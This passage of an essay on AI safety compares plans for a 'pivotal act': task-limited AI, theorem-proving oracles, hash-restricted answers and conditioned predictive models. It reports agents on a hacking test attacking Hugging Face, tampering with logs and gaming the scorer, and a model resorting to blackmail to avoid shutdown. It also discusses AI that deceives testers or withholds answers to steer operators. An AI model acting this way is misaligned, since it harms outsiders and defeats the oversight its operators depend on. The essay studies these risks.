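If the system has to be powerful, its developers can at least ask it to do as little as possible. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. The alternative is a "sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own, and its designers would need to give it a complete account of what is good. An AI told to cure cancer would only need to know what counts as a cure and which side effects to avoid, such as killing the patients. It could ask its users what they meant, and it would need only enough power for the job.

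Even a small task can lead to extreme behaviour if the AI tries too hard. Suppose somebody tells it to paint one car pink, and it tries to make the probability of success as high as possible. When it is 99.9% sure that the car is pink, it can still gain a little by adding another coat, guarding the garage, or painting more cars in case it has the wrong one. It lacks what Arbital calls "mild optimization", the ability to do a job well enough and stop. Developers would also need a way to keep side effects small. Telling the AI to minimise its impact could fail, because it might reorganise the whole universe to do so.

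Arbital estimates that restricting an AI to tasks might reduce the difficulty of alignment from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In the comments, alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the restriction would add much safety. He imagined an AI that usually predicts what its user would say instead of asking, and argued that it wouldn't need a deep understanding of human values to predict that the user won't order it to kill him. Christiano expected most of its mistakes to be harmless, and he thought an AI that had to ask people about every important decision would soon become impractical. Yudkowsky worried that a system searching for plans people would approve might find one that they approved by mistake and that killed them.

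Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build safely than a task AI. But he allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in "getting the AI to do anything you specify, at all". In that case, building a sovereign instead of a task AI would add only about 1% to the difficulty, so limiting the task would not make the AI much easier to build safely.

His own arguments in *AGI Ruin* make this second possibility look rather likely. The bar he sets there is low, a less than even chance of more than a billion deaths, and he thinks a team able to meet it could probably get the chance below 5% with only slightly more effort. But he thinks developers can't meet even the low bar, because they can reward the outputs they like but can't choose the goal that forms inside the system. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet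 humans invented contraception. The rewards are also unreliable, since a system can earn them by deceiving the people who give them.

Making the task smaller doesn't solve either problem. If developers can't make a system care about a particular thing in the world, they can't make it care about even one pink car. But a weaker system may be enough for a limited task, and a slightly wrong idea of the task may do less damage than a slightly wrong idea of everything people value.

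Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contained the simple methods that work. Future researchers would have found those methods over many attempts, which people attempting a pivotal act today would not get.

### The first real use

Soares has argued that people can't test a pivotal act on a smaller version first, as engineers often can with a dangerous design. He has never thought of a pivotal act with safe analogues to practise on, and nobody has proposed one that he finds realistic. He also thinks practice could be misleading, because an AI clever enough to design the technology for melting GPUs could probably tell when it was in an exercise, and an AI with hostile goals would have strong reason to behave well until the exercises ended.

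If the operators used an AI to emulate 50 researchers, they could scan a worm and then a mouse before they scanned a person, but the danger would begin with the mouse. An AI that can design the mouse scanner can already design molecular machines, and that ability makes it dangerous however small the job.

Developers may also find it hard to know when the first real use has arrived. In the second conversation, Yudkowsky described AGI as having a dial that produces more and more wealth until, at some unmarked point, the atmosphere catches fire. He contrasted this with nuclear power, where people get more wealth by building more plants. With AGI, he thinks, each increase in capability would bring in more money, and developers would have no warning that the next one was fatal.

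The best published answer to Soares is to replace the single leap with many small steps. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* proposes an AI whose only goal is to follow instructions. Its users wouldn't have to define human values, and they could work with it to keep it aligned as it becomes smarter and takes on harder work. This would fit the pivotal act Ngo proposed at the start of his first conversation with Yudkowsky, which was to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Research problems vary in difficulty, so users could start with ones they had already solved and gradually move on to harder ones. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong act to choose because it would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, both of which he considered more dangerous than designing nanomachines.

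Soares's argument also depends on his stated expectation that early AGI systems will be able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He admits that he has trouble picturing a smoother transition in which none of them could. If the transition is smooth, each system will be only a little stronger than the last, and people will be able to learn from failures they survive. That would largely answer the claim that no useful practice exists. But a system could still behave well at every step because it can tell that people are testing it.

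### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents did real damage outside the test they were taking. OpenAI was running them in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra, who work for METR, and Greenblatt, who works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why.

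According to Greenblatt's short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives METR's figures as more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

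This is better evidence for premise 3 than anything Ngo and Yudkowsky had in 2021. OpenAI had given the agents a limited task, and hundreds of them attacked a company unrelated to it because the attack might help them understand their scores. They didn't need to want power to do this. The attack also gives some support to premise 2, since the agents sought access and help that nobody had given them. It also shows that a rehearsal can be unsafe even with systems far too weak for a pivotal act.

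However, the test was likely to encourage this behaviour. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, and hacking simulated targets is closer to hacking a real company than doing mathematics is. Around 500 of the agents on the board stayed out of the attack, though that needn't mean they objected to it. At least one did object, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a copy of the report on LessWrong, quotes it judging another agent's activity malicious and deciding not to take part. Its refusal is weak evidence that the same developer's training can also produce restraint, but an operator attempting a pivotal act couldn't rely on that restraint if hundreds of other agents behaved differently.

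The investigation does not establish the causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators of such incidents should find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. OpenAI may be able to correct the problem if a few badly designed training runs were responsible, but it could get worse as agents become more capable if they generally learn to treat other people's computers as a means to a high score.

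Outsiders also have to rely on an investigation that OpenAI allowed on its own terms. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But a commenter on LessWrong criticised the company for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. He wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash.

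In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last. Yudkowsky's argument is one reason to take that possibility seriously. He expects some kinds of failure to appear only when an AI has a real chance of defeating its creators, and no current system has had one. A long period without incidents would therefore be weak evidence that a much stronger system was safe.

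An attack like this one is stronger evidence because it shows that current training can produce agents that harm outsiders while pursuing a narrow goal. It doesn't show that every later system will behave this way, since developers can study what went wrong and change the training. But even these agents were hard to study. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

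## Can an unaligned system be used if only checkable answers are accepted?

Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. One example is finding which of the numbers 3, 5, 8, 11, 13 and 16 add up to 24. Six numbers allow only 63 combinations, so trying them all takes a few minutes. A hundred numbers allow about 10³⁰, and nobody knows a method that always stays fast as the list grows. But if a stranger proposes 8 and 16, anyone can add them and see that the answer is right, whether or not the stranger is honest.

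People might be able to use an unaligned AI in the same way. They would ask it only questions of this kind, have a simple program check each answer, and throw away any that failed. They wouldn't need to know what the AI was trying to achieve, because its goals don't affect whether a sum is correct.

### An oracle that only proves theorems

The strictest version of this idea comes from an unfinished dialogue on Arbital between the imaginary Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm, and she keeps restricting it. At one stage, she allows it only to say which of two policies is better for surviving the arrival of powerful AI. Bob objects that even this one-word answer could lead humanity to choose a policy that ends with a hostile AI in charge.

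Alice finally restricts the AI to proving theorems that people have chosen in advance, using the standard axioms of set theory. A simple checker reads each proof and outputs 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Nobody ever sees the proof. The AI can't get a false theorem past a sound checker, and it can't hide a message in a proof that nobody reads. Bob agrees that this might be safe, but says it is now useless.

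Alice replies that the oracle could advance mathematics by more than people would manage in two hundred years. Bob answers that alignment researchers at MIRI rarely have an exact theorem they want proved. If they had always had such an oracle, some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own field would be perhaps a month ahead, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. Alice then suggests letting the oracle propose theorems too, but that would give it many ways to influence the design of future AI, which her restrictions were supposed to prevent.

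The oracle is safe because people fix the question so tightly that it can add only one bit of information. But to save the world, they would probably need it to supply an idea they didn't already have. Yudkowsky allows that somebody may yet think of a spectacularly clever use for the oracle, and says MIRI would then make it a high priority.

### Could proofs pay for a pivotal act?

One response is to keep the oracle but use it less directly. In *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (azsantosk, 2022), the owners of a theorem-proving AI would use it to make at least $100 billion in fields such as finance, nuclear energy and materials science. They would spend the money on an international organisation that persuades developers to stop dangerous research and supports a ban. The AI would also help the organisation find such research by trying to break common forms of encryption and looking for unknown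 security flaws. The author calls the plan stupid and hopes others will improve it.

A commenter pointed out that this is really two plans, one for getting rich and one for saving the world with a lot of money. The author agreed, and added that finding a very rich backer would probably be easier and wouldn't require waiting for the AI. But the author also hoped to get the security flaws and other valuable technology from the AI. These might help the organisation find dangerous projects, but the hard part would still be getting every developer to stop, which the author admitted to having thought much less about.

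The same author's earlier post, *An AI-in-a-box success model*, suggests a more useful division of work, in which people would write the long-term plan and divide it into steps. They would ask the AI only for technical help that they could test quickly and that didn't commit them to anything irreversible. For example, they could ask for a program that predicts share prices and then let it trade. If 550 out of 1,000 trades made money, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since a fair coin flipped 1,000 times has only about a one in a thousand chance of landing heads at least 550 times.

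Such a test is much easier to arrange than a formal proof, but it shows only that the program made money while people were watching, not what else it might do. It is also a poor way to check a pivotal act, because the most important effects of such an act are worldwide and meant to last.

### Leaving the oracle no choice

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022) tries to get more out of the oracle without giving it more freedom. The proposal starts with what computer scientists call NP, a class of yes-or-no questions. A question belongs to NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, the question might be whether some of the numbers in a list add up to 24. If the list contains 8 and 16, those two numbers are the evidence.

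The danger lies in letting people see the evidence, because the oracle can choose which correct answer to show them. In this example it could also have offered 11 + 13, 3 + 5 + 16, 3 + 8 + 13 or 5 + 8 + 11, and all five answers pass the check. The choice hardly matters with sums, but a request for a molecular machine might have a vast number of correct answers, and the oracle could pick one that also served a purpose of its own.

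The proposal is therefore to ask for one particular answer, such as the shortest, with ties settled by alphabetical order. Here the rule could be to use as few numbers as possible and then prefer the pair containing the smallest number, which leaves only 8 + 16. But the checker now has to confirm that no other answer ranks higher, by ruling out each number on its own and every pair containing 3 or 5. A large problem would have far too many possibilities to rule out one by one.

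Interactive proofs get round this. The checker asks the AI a series of questions, some chosen at random, that a liar could answer correctly only by luck. A colour-blind man can test a friend's claim that two balls have different colours in the same way. He holds the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

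Computer scientists have proved that this kind of questioning lets a checker with modest computing power verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an impractically long time (in technical terms, IP equals PSPACE). People could then extract a whole design by asking whether the required answer starts with a certain string of symbols, then a slightly longer one, and so on. Each question has only one correct reply, which is fixed in advance, so apart from a tiny chance of error, the AI can only give that reply or fail to answer.

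The proposal's author rates several possible uses:

| Use | Would it work? | Would it be pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware, finding security flaws | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing nanotechnology | Unclear | Clearly |
| Finding more powerful AI designs | Probably | No |
| Finding AI designs that people can understand | Unclear | Maybe |

Alice and Bob's dilemma therefore remains, in a milder form. The uses that would clearly work are probably not pivotal. The one use that would clearly be pivotal requires a mathematical description of a molecular machine and the process for making it, and the author doesn't claim to know how hard that description would be to write.

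The AI could still refuse to answer. If it solved every problem that led towards one design and none that led towards another, its operators might give up on the second design without realising that the AI had steered them away from it. They couldn't treat a failure to answer as proof of bad faith, because some problems really would be too hard. They could try a different AI or commit in advance to a list of questions, but they would need to know most of the plan already to write a good list. The author thinks this obstacle could be fatal to the approach.

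### Drawing an answer at random

*How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) suggests a less demanding way to limit the oracle's choice. The operators forbid nearly all possible answers at random and ask the oracle to find a good one among the rest.

Let *S* be the set of answers that satisfy the request, and let *D* be the set of dangerous answers within *S*. The operators pick a large number *m* and draw a random hash function, which assigns every possible answer a number from 0 to *m* − 1. They accept an answer only if it satisfies the request and its number is 0, so each answer in *S* has a 1 in *m* chance of remaining available. The chance that any dangerous answer remains is at most |*D*|/*m*, and the chance that no satisfactory answer remains is at most *m*/|*S*|, where |*D*| and |*S*| are the numbers of answers in each set.

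Suppose a trillion answers satisfy the request and a thousand of them are dangerous. If *m* is 100 million, an average of 10,000 satisfactory answers remain, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most 1 in 100,000. The oracle can choose any of them, because they are almost certainly all harmless.

Fischer's method doesn't need a formal proof. Any program can be used to check whether an answer is satisfactory, including a large language model, so people could ask for things they can't define mathematically. But *S* would then include every answer the program wrongly accepts, and the operators would have to hope that few of those were dangerous.

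The operators would also have to choose *m* without being able to count either set. Fischer thinks a wide range of values would work, because taking over the world is so difficult that plans for it should be many orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary good answers. But if the oracle found nothing, the operators would be tempted to try a smaller *m*. A deceptive oracle could wait until they lowered it enough to make a dangerous answer available.

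The method stops working if dangerous answers are common. Suppose 100 billion of the trillion answers are dangerous. With *m* at 100 million, about a thousand dangerous answers remain, and a hostile oracle will pick one. If the operators raise *m* to a trillion, they can expect about one answer to remain, with roughly a one in ten chance that it is dangerous.

Fischer accepts this limit. In the comments, Gwern argued that almost any ambitious plan is dangerous by default, because setting the AI free is a useful step towards so many goals. Fischer agreed that this was true of many ambitious goals, and said people should use the method only when a large share of the satisfactory answers don't involve freeing the AI. Another commenter doubted that any pivotal act would meet this condition, since most involve, at some point, technology that could easily take over the world.

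I find no answer to this objection in the exchange, and the wider case against attempting a pivotal act strengthens it. If most plans that would work include gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, dangerous plans can't be rare among them. A random draw protects people from an oracle that deliberately picks the worst plan, but it doesn't make a typical plan safe. Random draws look more promising for components. Fischer mentions software with an elaborate hidden backdoor, which should be very rare among programs that do the same job correctly.

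### What the request leaves out

A checker compares an answer with what people asked for, so it can't detect that they forgot to ask for something. Gwern imagines an oracle that writes an honest plan for curing cancer. The plan uses a common database program but leaves out the step of changing the default password. Strangers find the database, copy the oracle and put it online. The plan still satisfies the request, because the omission has nothing to do with curing cancer. Fischer replied that people could prevent this by keeping the oracle's computer off the internet and carrying out the plan on another machine. Ordinary precautions would deal with this particular mistake, because people already know about passwords.

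Unknown dangers are harder to exclude. Another comment uses the analogy of giving James Watt, the steam-engine pioneer, a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity. Watt could have precisely specified a machine that produced a certain amount of steam from very little fuel. A reactor would have met that specification, and checking the reactor against it would not have revealed the radiation, because Watt didn't know to rule it out. He could have protected himself by learning how the reactor worked, but that would have required physics that nobody in his time knew.

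*Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* proposes building up the ability to check things gradually. People would ask the AI for small, specialised programs that they could read and verify, then use those programs to help verify larger ones. One commenter liked the idea of machine-checkable proofs but doubted that they would be very useful. Finding the right specification is already one of the hardest parts of proving that software works, and it seems harder to hand over to an unfriendly AI than the proof itself. If the AI helps to write the specification, people have to check that too, and they can compare it only with their own idea of what they want.

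### The 722 manuscripts

Alice's prediction about mathematics no longer looks far-fetched. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and said they made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science, and the solution to a question about operator algebras from the 1940s, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

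Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

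Where OpenAI did use Lean, checking seems to have taken a manageable amount of time. A solution by the same model to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for the motion of fluids, was announced in September. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that finding the solution took about 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

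But a proof that passes the check may not be the proof that people are reading. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The argument factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. The model used the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², in its Lean version. Lean accepted the result, but that did not confirm the original argument.

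They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. In one place the paper states a stronger bound than the Lean code proves, and in another both the bound and the method differ. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't say that the paper is wrong. They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve that problem in general. Their argument concerns all possible texts, so people may still be able to translate a particular paper faithfully.

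For a pivotal act, the most important translation is from what people want into a formal request. Mathematicians had agreed on a precise statement of the Navier–Stokes problem before the model started work on it, but nobody has a comparable statement of "stop every dangerous AI project and harm no one".

OpenAI also gave up most of the restrictions that made Alice's oracle safe. It published the proofs for people to read, and more than half of the main results had no formal check. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when asked about this. If the suspicion is right, AI can already help with the work that Bob thought was holding his field back, but people would have to let it influence what they study.

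The release also illustrates how hard it would be to detect an AI that was deliberately withholding answers. The model left thousands of the problems unsolved. There is no evidence that it withheld anything, but no one could tell from its failures alone. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems for the sake of open science, which would also let people check whether other systems can solve them.

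So far, the many new mathematical results have not changed the strategic position. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture doesn't stop anybody from building a dangerous AI. The result most likely to have wide practical effects may be the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI announced on 26 October. The hypothesis set a limit on how fast any algorithm could solve a certain problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that experts can now begin to work out what the disproof means. Faster algorithms would help both careful and careless developers. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* warned that if such abilities became public, investment in more capable AI would probably increase.

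A good specification is more valuable now than when Alice and Bob were arguing. Back then, a researcher who defined a safe AI system in mathematical terms might have faced decades of work to prove that a particular design met the definition. A model like OpenAI's might now find the proof in days, and a proof checker could confirm it, so nobody would need to trust the model. But somebody would still have to write the definition and be right that it left nothing out.

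## How could a predictor conditioned on pro-human behaviour take the place of a pivotal act?

A predictor might be able to write the definition that people don't know how to write. People would tell it to assume that capable researchers had spent years on the problem, and it would output what those researchers would probably have published. It wouldn't need a goal or an exact specification to do this. This is one form of conditioning on pro-human behaviour, meaning people or AI systems acting competently and in good faith for human benefit.

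Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) set out this proposal in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They assume that nobody can yet read an AI's knowledge directly, and ask what people could still do safely with a system that only predicts. Their main example is AI safety research, chosen because they think it contains the hard parts of any equally ambitious use.

### How conditioning works

Suppose people give the predictor an announcement that a researcher has just started a project, and ask what she will report a year later. The predictor infers what kinds of researcher and project would best explain the announcement. It then estimates what she would try and learn during the year, and outputs the report she would probably write. The year's work doesn't appear in the output, but the report depends on how well the predictor models it.

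Later observations also change the probabilities the predictor assigns to earlier events. If somebody finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday.

People choose which observation to give a predictor, but the predictor infers the explanation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine telling a predictor that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. If it knows little about him, it might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. If it knows that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that there has been an earthquake. The same observation can therefore lead to very different predicted worlds, and users may not realise which one they are getting.

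A large language model can be seen as a predictor of this kind. Its "camera" is the whole process that turns events into text on the internet and then into training data. A prompt conditions the model on the existence of a piece of text, and the model predicts how that text continues. To do this well, the model needs some picture of the author and the author's surroundings. This describes what a good predictor achieves, not necessarily how it works. In a comment on the online version of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a co-author called this backwards inference from text to its source a conceptual handle and didn't expect a model to carry it out literally.

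### The diamond and the camera

People can condition a predictor only on what its cameras would show. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Paul Christiano and others, in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault. A thief could steal the diamond and cover the camera with a screen showing the diamond still in place. The predictor would forecast the same picture whether the diamond was safe or had been stolen this way.

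Suppose the predictor gives a 98% chance that the diamond stays where it is, a 1% chance of an open theft and a 1% chance of a theft hidden from the camera by a screen. If its users tell it that the camera will show a diamond, it can rule out the open theft. But the probability of the hidden theft rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 99. More cameras would help only if the thief couldn't fool them too.

An observation conditional is a condition on what would be seen or written, such as "the camera shows a diamond". Nobody knows how to give a predictor a condition on what is true, such as "the diamond is in the vault". So people can tell a predictor to assume that somebody has published a document that claims to solve alignment, but they can't tell it to assume that somebody has solved alignment.

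Hubinger and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution, which is probably how an article with that title would have read. When they presented the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), it wrote that the report contained a full solution. The new condition produced a more confident article, but they couldn't tell whether it was the model's best attempt at solving the alignment problem.

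Users could narrow the possibilities by specifying more observations, for example that the report stayed online for several days, none of them 1 April, and that other researchers published detailed reviews and signed statements that it was correct. Developers could also label every training document with its real date and web address, so that users could ask for a document from a particular site in a particular year.

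Asking a predictor for documents from the future is harder. GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper articles as fake when they were dated after 2022, even if it had classified the same articles as real when they had earlier dates. A request for a paper from 2050 might therefore produce a fictional paper of the kind someone would write today. Developers could train a model on documents in chronological order to give it practice at predicting later ones, but most of that practice would be at predicting only a short time ahead.

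### Predicting people, aligned AI or approval

Conditioning on pro-human behaviour can mean predicting well-meaning people, successfully aligned AI systems, or actions whose results people would approve of. These approaches differ greatly in safety.

Hubinger and colleagues choose to predict people. They think text written by people, even rare and unusual people, is fairly safe to read, but they would not say the same of text written by AI systems. A predictor could also go beyond imitating the people in its training data and describe a team that never existed, such as a group of excellent researchers who worked under perfect conditions for five years.

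The predicted world doesn't have to be pleasant. Users could ask about a world in which a nuclear war had destroyed much of civilisation but left some safety researchers alive, with decades to work before anyone could build a powerful AI. The survivors might have no way to use what they discovered, but readers in the real world could. But the more unlikely the research that users ask for, the greater the risk that the predictor attributes it to a hostile AI instead of people.

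Predicting aligned AI systems could in principle give access to abilities that no group of people has. Users might tell the predictor that every major laboratory had adopted a certain safe method, then have it predict what the resulting systems wrote. But they would need to know which method was safe, in which case they could use it themselves. The predictor would still let them assume better conditions than the real world offers, such as closer cooperation between laboratories and more thorough testing.

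They could also condition the predictor on news reports that a technique has worked, without describing the technique in detail. If the predictor gives the technique some chance of working, the reports will make success more likely in the predicted world, but if it gives the technique no chance, they will lead it to predict mistakes or deception. Hubinger and colleagues consider this approach mainly useful as a backstop, in case users try to exclude AI from the predicted world and fail.

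Predicting actions that people would approve of is the most dangerous of the three, though it sounds like the most direct way to get good results. A program would propose many actions, the predictor would forecast what the cameras would show after each, and the program would pick the action whose forecast people liked best. This combination is no longer a pure predictor, because it chooses outputs for their effects. It would also choose them for how those effects looked on camera, so an action that made people appear happy would do as well as one that made them happy.

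A wide search can favour actions that only appear to improve things. Real improvements have drawbacks, and somebody usually complains about them. An action that takes control of what people see can remove those complaints. If one such action is among a million that don't do this, and its result looks slightly better than all the others, a program that picks the best-looking result will choose it.

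### Reward as a condition

How much damage this does depends on how hard the system selects for approval. A formula for this also explains how ordinary training with rewards can act as a kind of conditioning.

Developers often train a language model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Many also add a penalty for moving away from the original model. They usually measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the new model's outputs. They then train the model to maximise its average score minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

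At the best balance, reward − β ln(new probability/old probability) must be the same for every output. If it were higher for one output, the model could improve its total by making that output more likely. Rearranging gives:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be scaled until they add up to 1.

Suppose a model can produce only two plans. The honest plan has an old probability of 99.9% and gets a reward of 0.9, because most people approve of its results. The faked plan has an old probability of 0.1% and gets a reward of 1, because everyone approves of what they see. The reward multiplies the odds of the faked plan by exp(0.1/β).

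| β | Odds of the faked plan multiplied by | New probability of the faked plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 | 96% |

A strong penalty keeps the faked plan almost as rare as it was before, but with a weak penalty it becomes the most common plan, even though people like it only slightly better than the honest one.

The formula becomes ordinary conditioning when β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking people how likely an output is to have some desired property, and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward. The formula then multiplies each output's old probability by the answer people gave, just as Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the evidence. Lowering β to 0.01 would be like counting the same approval as evidence from a hundred independent witnesses.

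Hubinger and colleagues take the formula from work by Tomek Korbak and others. It describes where ideal training would end up, but they don't know whether real training produces a conditioned predictor or turns the model into an agent. Models trained with rewards often settle on one kind of successful answer and ignore others that are equally good, which the formula doesn't predict.

Even if the formula holds, developers can't be sure which condition they have imposed. A reward for helpful answers could lead a model to predict either a helpful AI or one that is pretending to be helpful.

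### Five possible pivotal acts

Hubinger and colleagues list several uses of the predictor as possible pivotal acts. The most obvious is to have it write safety research. People would still have to decide whether the research was correct, because an observation conditional can specify that the research was reviewed favourably but not that it is correct. They would then have to build systems that follow its advice and get other developers to do the same. Unlike the theorem-proving oracle, the predictor could suggest new ideas as well as confirm old ones, but people could not check its research mechanically.

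A predictor could also help people identify a catastrophic AI before its release. A laboratory's staff could ask the predictor what cameras around the world would show some time after the release. Hubinger and colleagues would not trust a forecast that everything looked fine, since the AI might have taken over the cameras, but they think people could probably trust a forecast of catastrophe. This check would catch only systems that couldn't make things look normal on camera or didn't bother to. Somebody would still have to persuade the developers not to release the system, and do the same whenever another laboratory was ready to release one.

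Forecasts of the next few days might help with planning and persuasion. The predictor could test thousands of arguments on a predicted version of a rival laboratory's leaders, to find the one most likely to make them slow down or join forces. People would have to check that the argument was true, because the same search would also find persuasive falsehoods. They would also have to check what the rivals did afterwards, because an argument chosen for the reaction it gets may get the rivals to promise something without changing their behaviour.

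For science and engineering, users could ask the predictor for designs for brain emulation or very small-scale manufacturing. They would then have to build the machines, test them and decide how to use them. Hubinger and colleagues admit that this last step is unclear. Emulated researchers could work on alignment, but better manufacturing might mainly provide computers for stronger predictors that nobody would know how to use safely.

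Finally, the owners could earn money by predicting inventions in fields unrelated to AI. They could spend it on safety research, or pay researchers to stop making AI more capable. They would have to find projects worth funding and people willing to accept the offer. Money alone is no more pivotal when it comes from a predictor than when it comes from the stock market. (Forecasting share prices has a further problem, since people who trade on a forecast can make it come true.)

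The research comes closest to being pivotal, because a reliable and cheap alignment method could change what every developer builds. The warning and the persuasion would mostly give people more time, and the inventions and the money would help only those who already had a good plan.

### Other users of the same model

A careful laboratory could do all this safely and still fail to protect anyone, because others would soon have similar predictors. Hubinger and colleagues expect rivals to copy the general design, since the leader would have shown that it works and training a powerful model is expensive. But they don't expect rivals to copy the careful conditions, because trying a different prompt costs almost nothing.

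An employee of the careful laboratory could also create the danger by asking about her future great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or about share prices in the year she plans to retire. Either request could make the predictor describe a future that contains hostile AI, and show her what that AI would choose for her to read. So the laboratory would need filters for dangerous requests and firm internal rules about who could ask what.

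Other users might want to do harm. A government could ask for weapon designs from a world in which a long war had prevented anyone from building AGI. Terrorists could ask about a world in which a pandemic had prevented it instead, and then try to make the virus. Anyone who stole the model could do the same, which is why Hubinger and colleagues also want strong information security.

The easiest way to misuse the predictor would be to turn it into an agent. Yudkowsky had thought this would be easy with Ngo's planner too. *The Case for Predictive Models*, a follow-up written about a year later, expects superhuman predictors and agents to arrive at about the same time by default, because converting a predictor into an agent takes only some extra software. The first laboratory with a superhuman predictor would need to choose to use it as a predictor when it could deploy an AGI instead.

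Hubinger and colleagues think that powerful predictors would probably bring AGI closer, so the predictors' owners would have little time to use them. If the owners asked for modest help, somebody else might build a destructive AI first, which is the problem that a pivotal act is supposed to solve. But if they asked for a complete plan to save the world, they would run a greater risk of getting the plan that a hostile AI would write.

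Hubinger and colleagues expect people to use predictors gradually, for more ambitious work as the predictors improve, and don't think a single dramatic request is the best approach. An early predictor might only imitate a particular researcher who had slept well and was in a good mood. Since researchers do much better work on their best days than on their worst, a long run of predicted best days could help with designing experiments, writing code and criticising arguments. People would also learn how conditioning behaves before they relied on it for anything dangerous.

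According to *The Case for Predictive Models*, most reactions to the idea were positive, but there was little discussion of it and few people took it up. Researchers have more thoroughly tested the related idea of changing what a model expects of AI systems by changing the text it learns from.

### Does text about well-behaved AI make AI behave well?

A prompt adds a condition after training, but developers can also build one into the training data. If most of the training text about AI describes deceit and rebellion, the model may predict that behaviour when told that it is an AI. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives this as the main reason its Opus 4 model, in a test, resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down.

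In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each version trained on about 550 billion tokens of text, where a token is a word or part of one. One version got ordinary text, and another got text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which AI systems facing high-stakes decisions behaved well for one version and badly for the other.

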